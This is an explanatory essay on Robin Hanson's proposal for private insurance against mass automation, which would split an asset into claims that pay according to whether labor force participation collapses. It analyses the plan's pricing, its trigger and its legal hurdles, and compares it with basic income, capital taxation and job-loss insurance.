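# Robin Hanson's robot insurance: private hedges against automation compared with redistribution

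## What Hanson proposes and how it would pay out

Robots-took-most-jobs insurance is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for protecting workers against sudden mass automation. Workers would hold a financial asset that becomes valuable only if machines take most jobs within a few years, and otherwise expires worthless. The usual responses to this worry are public programs. Many governments already run social insurance, which is compulsory insurance funded by contributions or taxes, such as unemployment benefits. Some economists and campaigners want a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement. Hanson would rather people own their protection before mass automation happens than ask for it afterwards.

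Hanson writes on the blog Overcoming Bias that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages. Machines may someday displace nearly everyone from work, and this might happen quickly and with little warning. People who had lived on their wages could then starve unless they had charity or insurance. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson makes the same point in terms of ownership. Some people own AIs or the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land, but almost everyone else owns little or none of this. A sudden shift to an AI-run economy would enrich the owners and wipe out most of the wealth of everyone else, since that wealth was mainly their earning power. Hanson's insurance would make them owners too, but only if such a shift happened.

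Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and worked for nine years as a research programmer in artificial intelligence. He is best known for early work on prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay if some event happens, so that the price serves as a forecast. His robot insurance uses the same kind of contract to hedge against automation.

### How the idea developed

Hanson described the problem long before he proposed robot insurance. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagined engineers copying human brains into computers, and argued that cheap copying would drive wages down while total wealth rose. In the growth model from his later paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines raise wages at first by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, then lower them once computers do most jobs. Together, the two papers describe an economy that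 gets richer while wages collapse, where the people in danger are those who own nothing.

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson explains how automation could displace many workers suddenly. He compares tasks to a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground, and machine ability to a rising sea. The shoreline usually moves inland slowly, but if many jobs sit at about the same height, a small further rise floods them all. Hanson thought brain emulations, or "ems", were the most likely cause of such a flood, because an emulation would be about as good as a person at most things.

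Hanson began proposing insurance around 2016, the year of his book *The Age of Em*. In the post *World Basic Income* on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that "the ideal solution is global insurance," bought for citizens well in advance and paying out only when most humans lose their jobs. He thought the transition might be centuries away, but that if ems caused it, all jobs might be lost only five years after the first visible effects. He doubted that governments would prepare for anything so remote. He suggested a basic income shared among nations as a second best, and advised individuals and small groups to make their own arrangements. In July 2016, he said in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that everyone should have "assets or insurance" to cover their needs.

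Hanson's 2016 version still needed a "stable insurance supplier with sufficient reinsurance", meaning a company that could itself claim on other companies if too many customers claimed at once. The main advance of the plan he published in spring 2023 is that it needs no insurer. Insuring workers against AI was also one of the topics he discussed with technologists at the Foresight Institute's *AI Salon with Robin Hanson, GMU*, an evening in San Francisco. He was still lecturing on the book's scenario in *The Age of EM* (2026), a talk at a gathering in Puerto Rico.

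Hanson made these proposals while doubting that mass automation was near. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015), a review of Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*, he agreed that machines would probably take nearly all jobs in the long run but rejected Ford's case that it would happen soon. Computer prices had fallen sharply for 70 years while the rate of job displacement held fairly steady, and Hanson saw no sign that a large group of jobs was about to disappear at once. He had bet $1,200 at 12–1 odds that labor's share of US income would not fall below 40 percent by 2025. From informal talks with AI researchers, he guessed that human-level AI was at least two to four centuries away. AI has since advanced much faster than that guess implied. Even in 2023, Hanson called the sudden transition "perhaps not the most likely AI scenario", though likely enough to plan for.

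Hanson thought mass job loss was a remote danger, but he says the plan's merit hardly depends on the odds, because the price of cover moves with them. A dollar of cover should cost about a tenth of a cent if the chance of mass job loss is one in a thousand, and about ten cents if it is one in ten. In either case, the worker pays roughly what the cover is worth on average and collects when wages have gone.

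That seems right about the premium, but legal work and regulatory approval cost the same however low the odds, and a policy takes up just as much of the worker's attention. At very low odds, these burdens could easily outweigh the premium. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly complained that there are too many remote risks to insure against them all, and that once one is visibly approaching, it is too late to insure cheaply. Hanson argued for acting in 2023 because he saw AI as between those two stages. Many people were loudly worried about it, while most investors, he was fairly sure, still thought the risk remote.

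### The nine steps

Hanson lays out the plan in steps lettered A to I. Step A is to define the trigger event, E, so that anyone can check whether it has happened. He suggests a fall in the labor force participation rate, the share of the adult population working or looking for work, from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, by some date D. Workers don't have to prove a loss, and nobody has to assess claims. The drawback is basis risk, the risk that a worker suffers the loss but the contract does not pay, or pays too little. For example, a translator who loses her living while participation stands at 50% would get nothing.

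Step B is to collect assets, which Hanson calls A, that should keep substantial value whether or not E happens. Hanson's examples are index funds of global stocks, bonds and real estate. The funds should be global because the gains from an AI economy might be concentrated in a few cities that nobody can predict today. A worker whose savings are all in local property could lose the job and the savings at the same time.

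Step C is the clever part. Someone splits each asset into two claims, "A if E" and "A if not E". Say a share of the fund costs $100. A trustee locks the share away and issues both claims on it. If E happens by date D, whoever holds "A if E" gets the share. If date D arrives without E, whoever holds "A if not E" gets it. A person who holds both claims is certain to end up with the share, so the two together must cost what the share costs, or in Hanson's notation:

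p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E)

Traders would keep the combined price of the two claims equal to the price of the share. If a share traded at $100 and the two claims together sold for $98, anyone could buy both claims, recombine them and sell the share at a profit. If the claims sold for $102, anyone could buy a share, split it and sell the claims at a profit.

In steps D and E, workers can buy "A if E" and any willing investor can buy "A if not E". Suppose the first claim trades at $3 and the second at $97.

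| Holder | Pays now | If E happens by date D | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with "A if E" | $3 | One fund share | Nothing |
| Investor with "A if not E" | $97 | Nothing | One fund share |
| Both together | $100 | One fund share | One fund share |

If E happens and the share is still worth $100, the worker has turned $3 into $100. If E does not happen, the worker loses the $3, just as fire insurance holders lose their premium in a year without a fire. The investor then owns a $100 share for $97 and is about 3.1% ahead of someone who bought the fund directly. Over a ten-year contract, that is roughly 0.3% a year, the investor's only reward for risking the whole investment.

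This arrangement has no insurer that could default. An ordinary insurer that took $3 and promised $100 would have to find the other $97 for every customer at once, since mass automation hits all of them together. Here the $97 is already in the trust. Exactly one of the two claims will pay, and it pays with the share the trustee has held from the start. The arrangement can still fail if the trustee steals the share, a government confiscates it, or A itself collapses in value.

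In step F, once E happens, ex-workers own ordinary fund shares and sell them gradually to live on. People who lose their jobs before then can sell their claims early. If the market came to put the chance of E at 50%, the $3 claim would trade at about $50, assuming the fund is worth about the same with or without E. In step G, workers move to claims with a later date as D approaches, so that their cover does not lapse. The later claim will cost at least as much because it covers every case the earlier one did and some more. Investors are rewarded in step H, when D passes without E and their claims become full shares.

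Step I is a by-product, because the ratio p(A if E)/p(A), taken for several dates, would give everyone a running forecast of when robots might take most jobs. If the ratio were 3% for 2035 and 5% for 2040, the market would seem to put a 2% chance on this happening between those years.

Hanson treats the remaining arrangements as details. Workers would need advice on how well they could live on a given holding. Tech firms could buy the claims for their employees, and cities or regions for their residents. The larger obstacles are regulations that bar the sale of such claims to ordinary workers and a possible shortage of buyers and sellers.

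### What cover would cost

Hanson puts the cost of the insurance at $300 a year. He assumes a 1% yearly risk of losing a job that pays $30,000, which he takes as the US median wage.

The arithmetic is correct, but $300 a year buys a single payment of $30,000, which is one year's wage, and after E the job is not coming back. To replace the wage permanently, a worker needs a sum that yields $30,000 every year. At a 4% return, a reasonable figure for ordinary times, that sum is $750,000, and fair cover costs about $7,500 a year, or a quarter of the worker's pay. Few people earning $30,000 could afford that. At a 30% return, the sum drops to $100,000 and the premium to about $1,000 a year. Hanson's $300 is enough only if returns after E reach about 100% a year. These premiums exclude fees and any extra return investors might want for taking on a risk of this size.

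So the price of Hanson's insurance depends heavily on how fast the economy grows after E. Hanson expects extremely fast growth, and he gives three reasons in his 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum. Factories can produce machine workers far faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, which alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once computers make up most of the workforce, the cost of a worker falls at that rate too. Faster growth also puts more computers into use and more money into improving them, which speeds up innovation.

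Hanson bases his estimate of the jump's size on history. The farming and industrial revolutions each sped up growth by a factor of between 60 and 250, and another jump like those would have the world economy doubling every week to every month. If the change came on as gradually as the industrial revolution did, output would be doubling yearly within three years of the first clear departure from trend. The wealth of people who own real estate or machine-making businesses would grow about as fast as the economy, and interest rates would be similarly high. At those rates, a single year's wage invested in the right assets could support a person indefinitely. However, two or three past revolutions are little evidence to base a pension on, and a worker who buys $300 of cover because of them is also betting that the next jump will be as large.

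More modest forecasts fall in between. Bayesian Investor's *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs* (2025), a blog post about what would happen to the US economy if half of all workers lost their jobs around 2030, assumes growth of 30% a year with interest rates to match. That supports the $1,000 premium. The post also raises a problem with step B, because a quick rise in interest rates from 4% to 30% would cut the market value of banks' mortgages and bonds by at least 60%. If Hanson is right about growth, bond funds are therefore a poor choice for A. The blogger expects turmoil on the scale of the pandemic, with markets mostly recovering in one to two years, but ex-workers would be selling shares to buy food during those years. Stocks should gain overall, but the guess of a $10 trillion rise is one of the post's least confident, and the blogger wouldn't bet heavily against $100 trillion.

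One commenter on Overcoming Bias estimated a far higher price than Hanson's. The commenter argued that because work would be gone forever, A would have to provide something like a permanent basic income, which would take about $10 million per person. With a 1% to 10% chance of E, the premium would have a present value of $100,000 to $1 million. Hanson replied that workers can build up cover slowly instead of buying it all at once, and that if they can't collectively afford enough, the only option left is to take from others, which "may not end well".

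The reply deals with cash flow but not with the $10 million figure, which looks much too high. At 4%, that sum would yield $400,000 a year. It matches a $30,000 income only if capital earns 0.3%, a strange assumption for an economy that has just automated nearly all its work. The commenter is right, though, that cover for one year and cover for life are different products. Another commenter defended one-year cover by comparing it to life insurance, which used to pay a widow a lump sum to live on until the children were old enough to work. That comparison helps Hanson only if the ex-worker later gains a source of income, as the widow did from her grown children, and the only candidate is fast growth in whatever the ex-worker still owns.

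### What the prices would reveal

The same uncertainty creates a flaw in Step I. The ratio p(A if E)/p(A) equals the probability of E only if A is worth the same whether or not E happens, and Hanson's account of growth implies that A's value will depend on E.

Suppose the chance of E is 2%, and a fund share would be worth five times as much if E happened as it would otherwise. Buyers of "A if E" are then paying for a 2% chance at something five times as valuable. If π is the chance of E and k is the number of times more A is worth in E, the ratio is

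πk / (πk + 1 − π)

which here is 0.10/1.08, or about 9%. Someone who read the ratio as a probability would overstate the danger more than fourfold. The error can also run the other way. The $3 price in the worked example fits a 0.6% chance of E if A would be worth five times as much, and a chance of nearly 6% if A would be worth half as much.

Attitudes to risk would also affect the ratio. Workers who expect to be destitute in E would pay more than the fair price for money that arrives then, which would push the ratio up. Rich investors would pull it down, because they expect to be even richer in E and would value an extra dollar less. These distortions would cancel exactly, leaving the ratio at the true 2%, if the investors who set the price kept all their wealth in A and cared equally about every doubling of it. Real markets would contain a mix of workers and rich investors.

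If the ratio rose from 3% to 6%, traders might think E had become more likely, or they might expect capital to earn more afterwards, and nobody could tell which from the ratio alone. A second contract that paid a fixed amount of cash if E happened would help separate the two explanations, because its price would not depend on the fund's value. Hanson was already asking for ordinary prediction markets of this kind in 2015.

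## Could such a market exist, and has anyone tried?

Hanson chose labor force participation as the trigger because it is public and easy to measure. When a reader of Overcoming Bias doubted this, Hanson replied that participation has a long, reliable record and should stay easy to measure even through disruption from automation. He may be right, but participation counts people who are looking for work as well as those who have jobs.

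### What the trigger would miss

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official monthly report on US jobs, put labor force participation at 61.8% in November 2026, or 170.5 million of the 275.8 million civilians aged 16 and over. Participants include anyone who did any paid work in the survey week. They also include the unemployed, whom the bureau defines as people who had no work that week, were available for it and had actively looked in the previous four weeks. An accountant who loses her job and sends out an application every few weeks is still a participant.

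The table applies these definitions to the November figures, holding the population and the 6.9 million people already unemployed constant.

| Situation | Participation | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with jobs | Would the contract pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 61.8% | 4.0% | 59.3% | No |
| Half of workers lose their jobs and keep looking | 61.8% | 52.0% | 29.7% | No |
| Half lose their jobs and stop looking | 32.2% | 7.7% | 29.7% | No |
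| Three in four lose their jobs and stop looking | 17.3% | 14.4% | 14.8% | No |
| Nine in ten lose their jobs and keep looking | 61.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% | No |
| Nine in ten lose their jobs and stop looking | 8.4% | 29.6% | 5.9% | Yes, if fast enough |

The contract would not pay out even if machines took nine in ten jobs, so long as the people who lost them kept looking for work. Many would have a reason to, because US states generally require people on unemployment benefits to search for work. More generous benefits could therefore delay the payout. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%.

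Read literally, Hanson's ten-year limit covers only the fall in participation from 35% to 10%. A steady decline from today's level could therefore take about twenty years and still trigger a payout, provided the contract ran that long. But workers would collect nothing if participation dropped to 35% in three years and then took twelve more to fall below 10% because the last jobs were the hardest to automate.

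Hanson's partial answer is that people who lose their jobs early can sell "A if E" as its price rises. This works only if traders expect most of the remaining jobs to disappear too. If half of all jobs vanished and traders thought the other half were safe, the claim would stay cheap just when 80 million people needed the money. The first people to lose their jobs would probably get the least, because they would sell before the price had risen much.

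A trigger based on the employment-to-population ratio, the share of adults with jobs, would fix much of this. As the table shows, that ratio falls by the same amount whether or not people keep looking for work. The contract could also pay in stages, giving workers some of the asset when the ratio fell below 45% and more when it fell below 30%. That would cost more, because smaller collapses are more likely. The contract would also need a waiting period, because the ratio dropped by about ten points in two months in spring 2020 and then mostly recovered.

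Both triggers depend on the government continuing to publish the figures. The bureau has no household data for October 2025 because of a federal shutdown, and E might disrupt the government more than a budget dispute does. A sensible contract would name a substitute measure in advance. One candidate might be the public tool that California launched in mid-2026 to give early warning of AI-driven job loss (Constantz 2026, *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow*). But an index of AI-driven losses requires someone to judge which losses AI caused, a judgment that Hanson's trigger avoids.

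### Insuring one person's job

Most workers would presumably prefer a policy that paid when they lost their own job. Private insurers rarely sell one, and the economist Nathaniel Hendren, in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (2017), attributes this to what workers know about their own prospects. He used surveys that asked people to estimate their chance of losing their job. Their answers helped predict who would lose theirs, even after he accounted for many facts an insurer could observe.

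Suppose 100 workers look identical to an insurer, but 90 have a 2% chance of losing their job and ten have a 30% chance. The average risk is 4.8%, so the insurer has to charge at least $4.80 for $100 of cover. That is more than double the $2 expected payout for the 90 safer workers, and many decline. The remaining customers are riskier on average, so the insurer raises the price and more people leave. In a draft of his study, Hendren (2015) calculated that workers would have to accept a markup of at least 75% for a private market to exist, far above estimates of what they would pay. The published version concludes that private policies would lose money at any price.

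Private insurance against job loss seems to be missing because the people keenest to buy it are the most expensive to cover, rather than because of a lack of interest. Hendren found that people who learn they may lose their job cut their spending, and that their spouses become more likely to start working, which suggests that they value protection.

A national trigger largely avoids this. A worker who hears that her employer is planning layoffs learns almost nothing about national participation, and she cannot bring E about by quitting. Nobody has to decide whether a machine, a recession or a bad manager cost her the job. Staff at AI companies might still foresee E before other investors, though, and buy "A if E" from people who know less.

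*Automation Insurance*, a blog post from the forecasting organization Institute for the Future, proposes insuring individual jobs. Each monthly premium would extend a one-year policy by a month. If automation eliminated the holder's job during that year, the insurer would pay for retraining. Premiums would rise with the risk, up to a monthly limit, so workers could take a rising premium as a warning to start planning a new career.

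That could help a travel agent who has another career to move into, but it would do little after E, when there might be no job to retrain for. It also has Hendren's problem, because travel agents who saw their bookings disappearing would be the first to sign up, and the limit on increases would stop the insurer from charging them the full cost.

### Who would sell the cover

Hanson's version would need many sellers for most workers to buy insurance. About 163.6 million Americans have jobs. Giving each of them $30,000 after E would take $4.9 trillion. Giving each enough capital to produce $30,000 a year indefinitely would take $123 trillion at a 4% return, or $16 trillion at 30%. Based on the bureau's figures for hourly earnings and weekly hours, average private-sector pay is about $68,000 a year, and replacing that amount would more than double each sum.

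The Federal Reserve estimated US household net worth in late 2025 at roughly $180 trillion, but much of that is in homes, private businesses and pensions that few people would hand to a trustee. Permanent cover at ordinary returns is therefore not feasible. The 30% case is more feasible, especially if the assets gain value in E. If they became worth five times as much, about $3 trillion held in trust today would provide the $16 trillion. Foreign investors could also supply some of the assets.

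The best candidates to sell are people who think E is very unlikely and people who would be rich after E anyway. A founder with most of her wealth in an AI company can afford to lose an index fund in E, because her other shares would probably have risen sharply. An ordinary pension fund is a worse candidate, since it would lose the asset just as its members lost their wages. In the earlier example, sellers earned only about 0.3% a year extra for risking everything they put in. That might attract the first few billion dollars, but workers would probably have to pay well above the fair price to attract trillions.

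Workers also face a problem when their cover runs out. Suppose a worker holds a claim dated 2036 that cost her $3. In 2035, a breakthrough convinces traders that E is likely by 2042, though not within the year. Her old claim is now almost worthless, and a new ten-year claim costs $40. She was insured against E happening before 2036, but not against news that it was likely to happen later. A thirty-year claim would have protected her, but investors on the other side would then have to wait thirty years for their shares or find someone to buy their claims.

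No market quotes a price for Hanson's E, so it is unclear whether cover is still cheap in late 2026. The public forecasts concern milder events. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, had predicted that AI could automate most white-collar jobs within one to five years. Economists are much less alarmed. *What history tells insurance about AI* (Sellers, 2026) describes a June 2026 Wall Street Journal survey in which five economists expected net job losses, eight expected no significant change and two expected growth. US unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November.

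Even if Amodei and Suleyman are right, E might not happen, because participation could stay above 10% after most white-collar jobs disappeared. The strict trigger probably keeps the cover cheap. If investors put the chance of E within ten years at 5%, and expected the fund to be worth the same either way, $100,000 of cover would cost $5,000. At 30% it would cost $30,000, a year's pay for the worker in Hanson's example. Cover that paid out when half of all jobs disappeared would protect far more people, but anyone who took the white-collar forecasts seriously would charge a lot for it.

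### Earlier markets in economic risk

The economist Robert Shiller proposed markets for risks of this kind well before Hanson. In *Macro Markets* (1993), he argued for long-term contracts on national incomes and other large economic quantities, so that people could hedge against a decline in their country's economy. In *The New Financial Order* (2003), he proposed "livelihood insurance", which would pay when an index of earnings in the holder's occupation fell. He chose an index for much the same reason as Hanson: one dentist can hardly affect the average income of all dentists. Unlike Hanson's contract, livelihood insurance would cover the slow decline of a single profession.

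Shiller's firm MacroMarkets also tried something close to a split asset. In 2009 it listed a pair of securities on US house prices, one gaining when prices rose and the other when they fell, both backed by a shared pool of safe assets. They attracted little money, and the firm closed them within about a year. This structure didn't need an insurer either, but it did need buyers for both securities.

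Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank had more success with contracts on US payroll figures, which they began auctioning in October 2002. GlobalCapital's *Economic Derivatives* presented the product as a possible step toward Shiller's vision of sharing risk. Shortly before an official jobs release, traders bid for options whose payouts depended on the published number. Some were "digital" options, which pay a fixed amount if the number passes a set level, much as a cash version of Hanson's contract would.

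The first two auctions generated about $19 million of options by face value, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Government Economy Data Derivatives Auctions Complete*. The second auction was three times the size of the first, but its forecast was worse. The first implied a loss of 38,000 jobs and the second a loss of 18,000, while the official figure was a loss of 43,000. Two auctions are far too few to judge such markets, but they show that more trading doesn't always produce a better forecast.

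The business grew for several years. In 2005 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange joined Goldman Sachs in running the auctions. CME Group, the exchange's owner, quoted a Goldman executive as saying that volume had nearly tripled in a year. Global Custodian's *CME Launches Economic Derivative Auction* dates the exchange's first auction, on new claims for unemployment benefits, to September 2005. A year later, CME Group (2006) announced a fifth auction for each payroll release. The auctions later ended, but it is unclear why.

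The exchange's separate payroll futures and options did much worse, even though the exchange was established and the payroll number is one of the most closely watched in finance. CME Group's *Delisting of Nonfarm Payroll Futures and Options Effective Monday, December 5, 2011* (2011) records that they had never traded.

The general public can now trade event contracts on jobs data too. Kalshi, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) licensed as an exchange in 2020, has offered contracts on the US unemployment rate. Like the payroll auctions, these mostly serve people who want to bet on the next few reports. A bond trader can profit from a payroll surprise within minutes, but someone who buys robot insurance may wait ten years to find out that they have lost their money.

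### What US law allows

Hanson blames regulation but names no statute. In the comments under his post, he wrote that the plan "is now illegal" and that "A if E" is a derivative, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates. The law doesn't seem to ban the plan outright, though it would certainly make a public launch expensive.

A trust that sells the public claims on its fund shares is issuing securities, so the Securities Act of 1933 would normally require it to register them with the SEC. The Investment Company Act of 1940 would probably apply too, because the trust would resemble an investment fund. The Commodity Exchange Act, as amended in 2010, treats many contracts that pay on an economic event as swaps. Individuals can generally trade swaps outside a licensed exchange only if they have more than $10 million invested, or more than $5 million if they are hedging. A split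 asset is partly a fund share and partly a bet on an event, so its issuer might have to satisfy both the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates swaps.

A contract that paid $100 in cash if participation fell below 10% would probably face fewer obstacles. The CFTC can block event contracts on subjects such as war, terrorism and gaming, but employment is not on the statutory list. However, if share prices rose fivefold during E, a worker's $100 would buy only a fifth as much of the fund as before. One reader of Hanson's post suggested avoiding the problem in Britain with a mutual club that had separate membership classes for workers and investors, but no such club seems to exist.

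### Who has taken it up

Almost nobody has tried to create such a market. Hanson wrote in 2023 that he had long known many people who were very worried about AI but had not persuaded any of them to pursue the plan. One reader replied that they were about to draft a version combined with a retraining fund, but no product appears to have followed. As of December 2026, there is no sign that anyone has issued a split asset with Hanson's trigger or run a pilot, or that any employer or city has bought this insurance for its workers or residents.

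The nearest commercial attempt is SingularityShield, which the London startup Singularity (2025) announced in May 2025. The policy would pay up to half of a worker's net salary for three, six or twelve months if the worker lost their job and the firm's index of AI risk for that occupation had passed a set level. Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* reported that it would start with office workers in the US and UK. Requiring both conditions avoids disputes about why an individual lost a job, but people who expect to lose theirs would still be the most eager to buy. The company also runs the index used to determine whether it must pay.

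It isn't clear that Singularity ever sold a policy. At launch it said instant quotes were "coming soon" and did not name the insurers behind the cover. It also said it was backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, but Y Combinator's page *Singularity* describes a different company, which makes weapons interceptors. Another startup, *eve*, advertises monthly income for software engineers who lose their jobs to AI, but its BetaList page describes the prices as indicative and lists the product as not yet launched.

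Ordinary job-loss cover exists in some countries. In India it comes as an add-on, according to the Hindi news outlet Patrika (2026). Russian insurers also sell it, but the economist Nina Gukasova says in Агентство «Москва»'s *Страховка от увольнения может стать новой нормой в эпоху ИИ* that distrust of insurers and confusion about terms hold back sales. She thinks it may spread first as an employer benefit, which is also how Hanson hoped his robot insurance might start. US policy proposals have focused on expanding public benefits or creating schemes such as the "transition insurance" Litan proposes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

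Readers of Overcoming Bias offered several explanations for the lack of interest. One said that fears about AI were too abstract for people who saw low unemployment and little effect on their own lives. Cost matters too. The Institute for the Future's post estimated that 60% of Americans could not cover a $500 emergency from savings, and people without those savings are unlikely to spend $300 a year on a remote risk. But cost doesn't explain why well-paid AI researchers haven't bought cover, or why their employers haven't bought it for them.

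Disbelief explains the lack of a market even less. People who think mass automation is impossible should be happy to sell cover against it, and many prominent people now take each side of that question. An old forum thread, *Mac's Unemployment Nightmare Insurance Policy*, shows how such a trade might start. Mac jokingly offered cover that would pay out if US unemployment passed 35%. One commenter proposed paying him $1,000 for each year it stayed below that level, in exchange for $20,000 if it didn't. Another asked why anyone would buy the policy when stocks would probably rise in that scenario. The people most convinced that E is coming may already have such a hedge, particularly if they own shares in AI companies.

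Other readers expected machines to make goods so cheap that nobody would need insurance. One asked how food could become harder to get if machines grew far more than their owners could eat. To a related suggestion that people could grow their own food, Hanson replied that this requires owning a farm. Land would remain scarce however cheap labor became, and a person with no income would still have to pay rent. Still, someone who expects abundance has little reason to buy insurance, even if they are certain that robots will take their job.

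Legal barriers probably explain why no retail product exists in the US, where a startup would have to pay for registration before knowing whether anyone would buy. But they don't explain why wealthy people who disagree about automation don't seem to have traded such contracts privately, as they could. Weak demand looks like the bigger obstacle. A technology company could test this fairly cheaply by offering its staff either a small amount of Hanson's insurance or its cost in cash.

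## The public alternatives: basic income, capital taxes, social insurance and job protection

Hanson's insurance covers only a near-total collapse of work, but automation could do a lot of harm without causing one. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) set out four scenarios for the US economy over the next 30 years. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the second, growth is the same but only the richest fifth gain. In the third, some workers also lose their jobs, which lowers labor force participation by one percentage point. In the fourth, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth and all the gains go to capital owners in the richest fifth, while participation falls by four points and unemployment rises by two.

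A four-point fall would take participation from about 62% to 58%. Hanson's contract pays only if participation falls below 10%, so it would not pay in any of these scenarios. The three economists chose the scenarios as illustrations and did not estimate how likely each was, so they are not evidence against a bigger collapse. Workers still do badly in the fourth scenario. After 30 years the economy is 35% larger than it would be without AI, but people who keep their jobs earn nothing extra, and people who lose them are presumably worse off.

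### Basic income

A UBI pays everyone all the time, so it needs no trigger. As a fallback, Hanson suggested on Overcoming Bias a very small UBI, set at a fixed share of average income. The US average was then about $50,000 a person, so a 10% UBI would have paid $5,000 a year. Hanson thought people could survive on this because he had visited a commune of 90 adults in rural Virginia whose average income was about the same.

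He calculated that a tax of less than 10% on income above $5,000 would cover the cost. That is right if the government only tops up people with less than $5,000. If everyone gets the full payment, the program costs 10% of all income but the tax applies to slightly less than all income, so the rate has to be a little over 10%.

The payment would rise automatically with the economy. If automation made average income ten times higher, the same tax rate would give everyone $50,000 a year, even if hardly anyone had a job. But a payment that large depends on the enormous growth Hanson expects. In the fourth scenario from Dynan and colleagues, his $5,000 would rise to only $6,750.

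A national UBI would have the same weakness as savings held in local property, because a country without any of the new industry could lose its jobs and tax revenue together. Hanson therefore proposed a World Basic Income, paid by a coalition of nations from a shared pool of assets and contributions. Every citizen of the coalition would get the same amount, so member nations would have less reason to fear that poor migrants were coming for the benefits. However, the payment could be no higher than the poor member nations could afford, so it would do little for poor people in the rich ones. Hanson admitted that this was probably too much to ask of governments.

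Advocates of UBI often present it as a way both to prevent destitution and to share the gains from automation. An essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a survey of experts, argues that a guaranteed income floor and a share of productivity gains would turn "nonhuman labor into human security and human agency." It warns of backlash and instability if a few people capture the gains while others' incomes fall to zero.

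The obvious objection to UBI is its cost. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. Replacing existing benefits with UBI would save money, but it would shift support from poor, elderly and disabled people to childless adults of working age. A small payment that grows with the economy avoids much of the expense but provides little help until the economy grows.

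Critics also worry about work. Solon and Gramm (2026), in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that past safety nets failed and that new ones could idle millions of workers. This concern is reasonable while employers are still hiring, but matters much less if there are permanently too few jobs. Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects to UBI from the left. In Democracy's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he argues that the goal should instead be "universal economic dignity", and his plan includes job creation as well as financial support.

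Many Americans seem to agree with Sperling. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 people about a future in which robots could do almost any job better and cheaper. Two-thirds thought it would be mostly a bad thing because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income then, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose UBI. Like UBI, Hanson's insurance would replace only the income from a job.

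### Taxing and sharing capital

If wages disappear, governments will have to raise most of their revenue from capital or from what its owners spend. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue for taxing capital heavily. They claim that saving by the rich used to limit inequality. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as people accumulated hammers, each one earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that can use the hammers would remove this limit. The rich save more and earn higher returns than other people, so their share of income could then keep growing.

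Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and the richest 1% hold 54% of the public shares that households own, while the bottom half holds 1%. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, have grown from 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19% today. This is also a problem for Hanson's insurance, because if private companies make the biggest gains from AI, a worker whose claim turns into a public index fund will miss them.

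Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, with the proceeds going to people who own little. They prefer to redistribute capital itself, since ownership brings power as well as income. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than other capital taxes would.

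Trammell and Patel accept that their plan would slow growth. In a fully automated economy, growth would depend on how much people saved and invested, so a tax that reduced saving would reduce the growth rate. Capital could also leave more quickly than it does now. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money in the other. If returns are 5%, it takes around a decade for the second country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. They therefore think the tax needs international cooperation, but a country that refused to cooperate might attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others. Governments could tax land and natural resources without driving them abroad, but these earn only about 5% of world income.

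In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that such taxes would hurt workers during the transition. He assumes that savers need a return of perhaps 3% to 5% before they will invest. If they need 4% and the government takes half the return, a machine has to earn 8% to be worth buying. Companies would buy fewer machines, and workers who depend on those machines would produce and earn less. Albrecht also doubts that capital's share of income will reach 100%, and thinks it might stop rising at 60% or 70%.

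This is a strong objection to imposing a very high tax now, but it is much weaker in the case Trammell and Patel have in mind, an economy that no longer needs labor. Both arguments could be right at different times, and a tax that rose automatically with capital's share of income would fit both. Lawmakers might have to pass it early, though. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting until the shift is unmistakable could give vested interests time to block a response.

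The current US tax system would collect relatively little from such a shift. In their fourth scenario, faster growth leaves federal debt 49% of GDP lower after 30 years than it would otherwise be. If the richest fifth got the extra income through wages as well as capital, the reduction would be 94% of GDP. The reductions differ because the economists put the tax rate at roughly 15% for the new capital income and 26% for the richest fifth's income in general.

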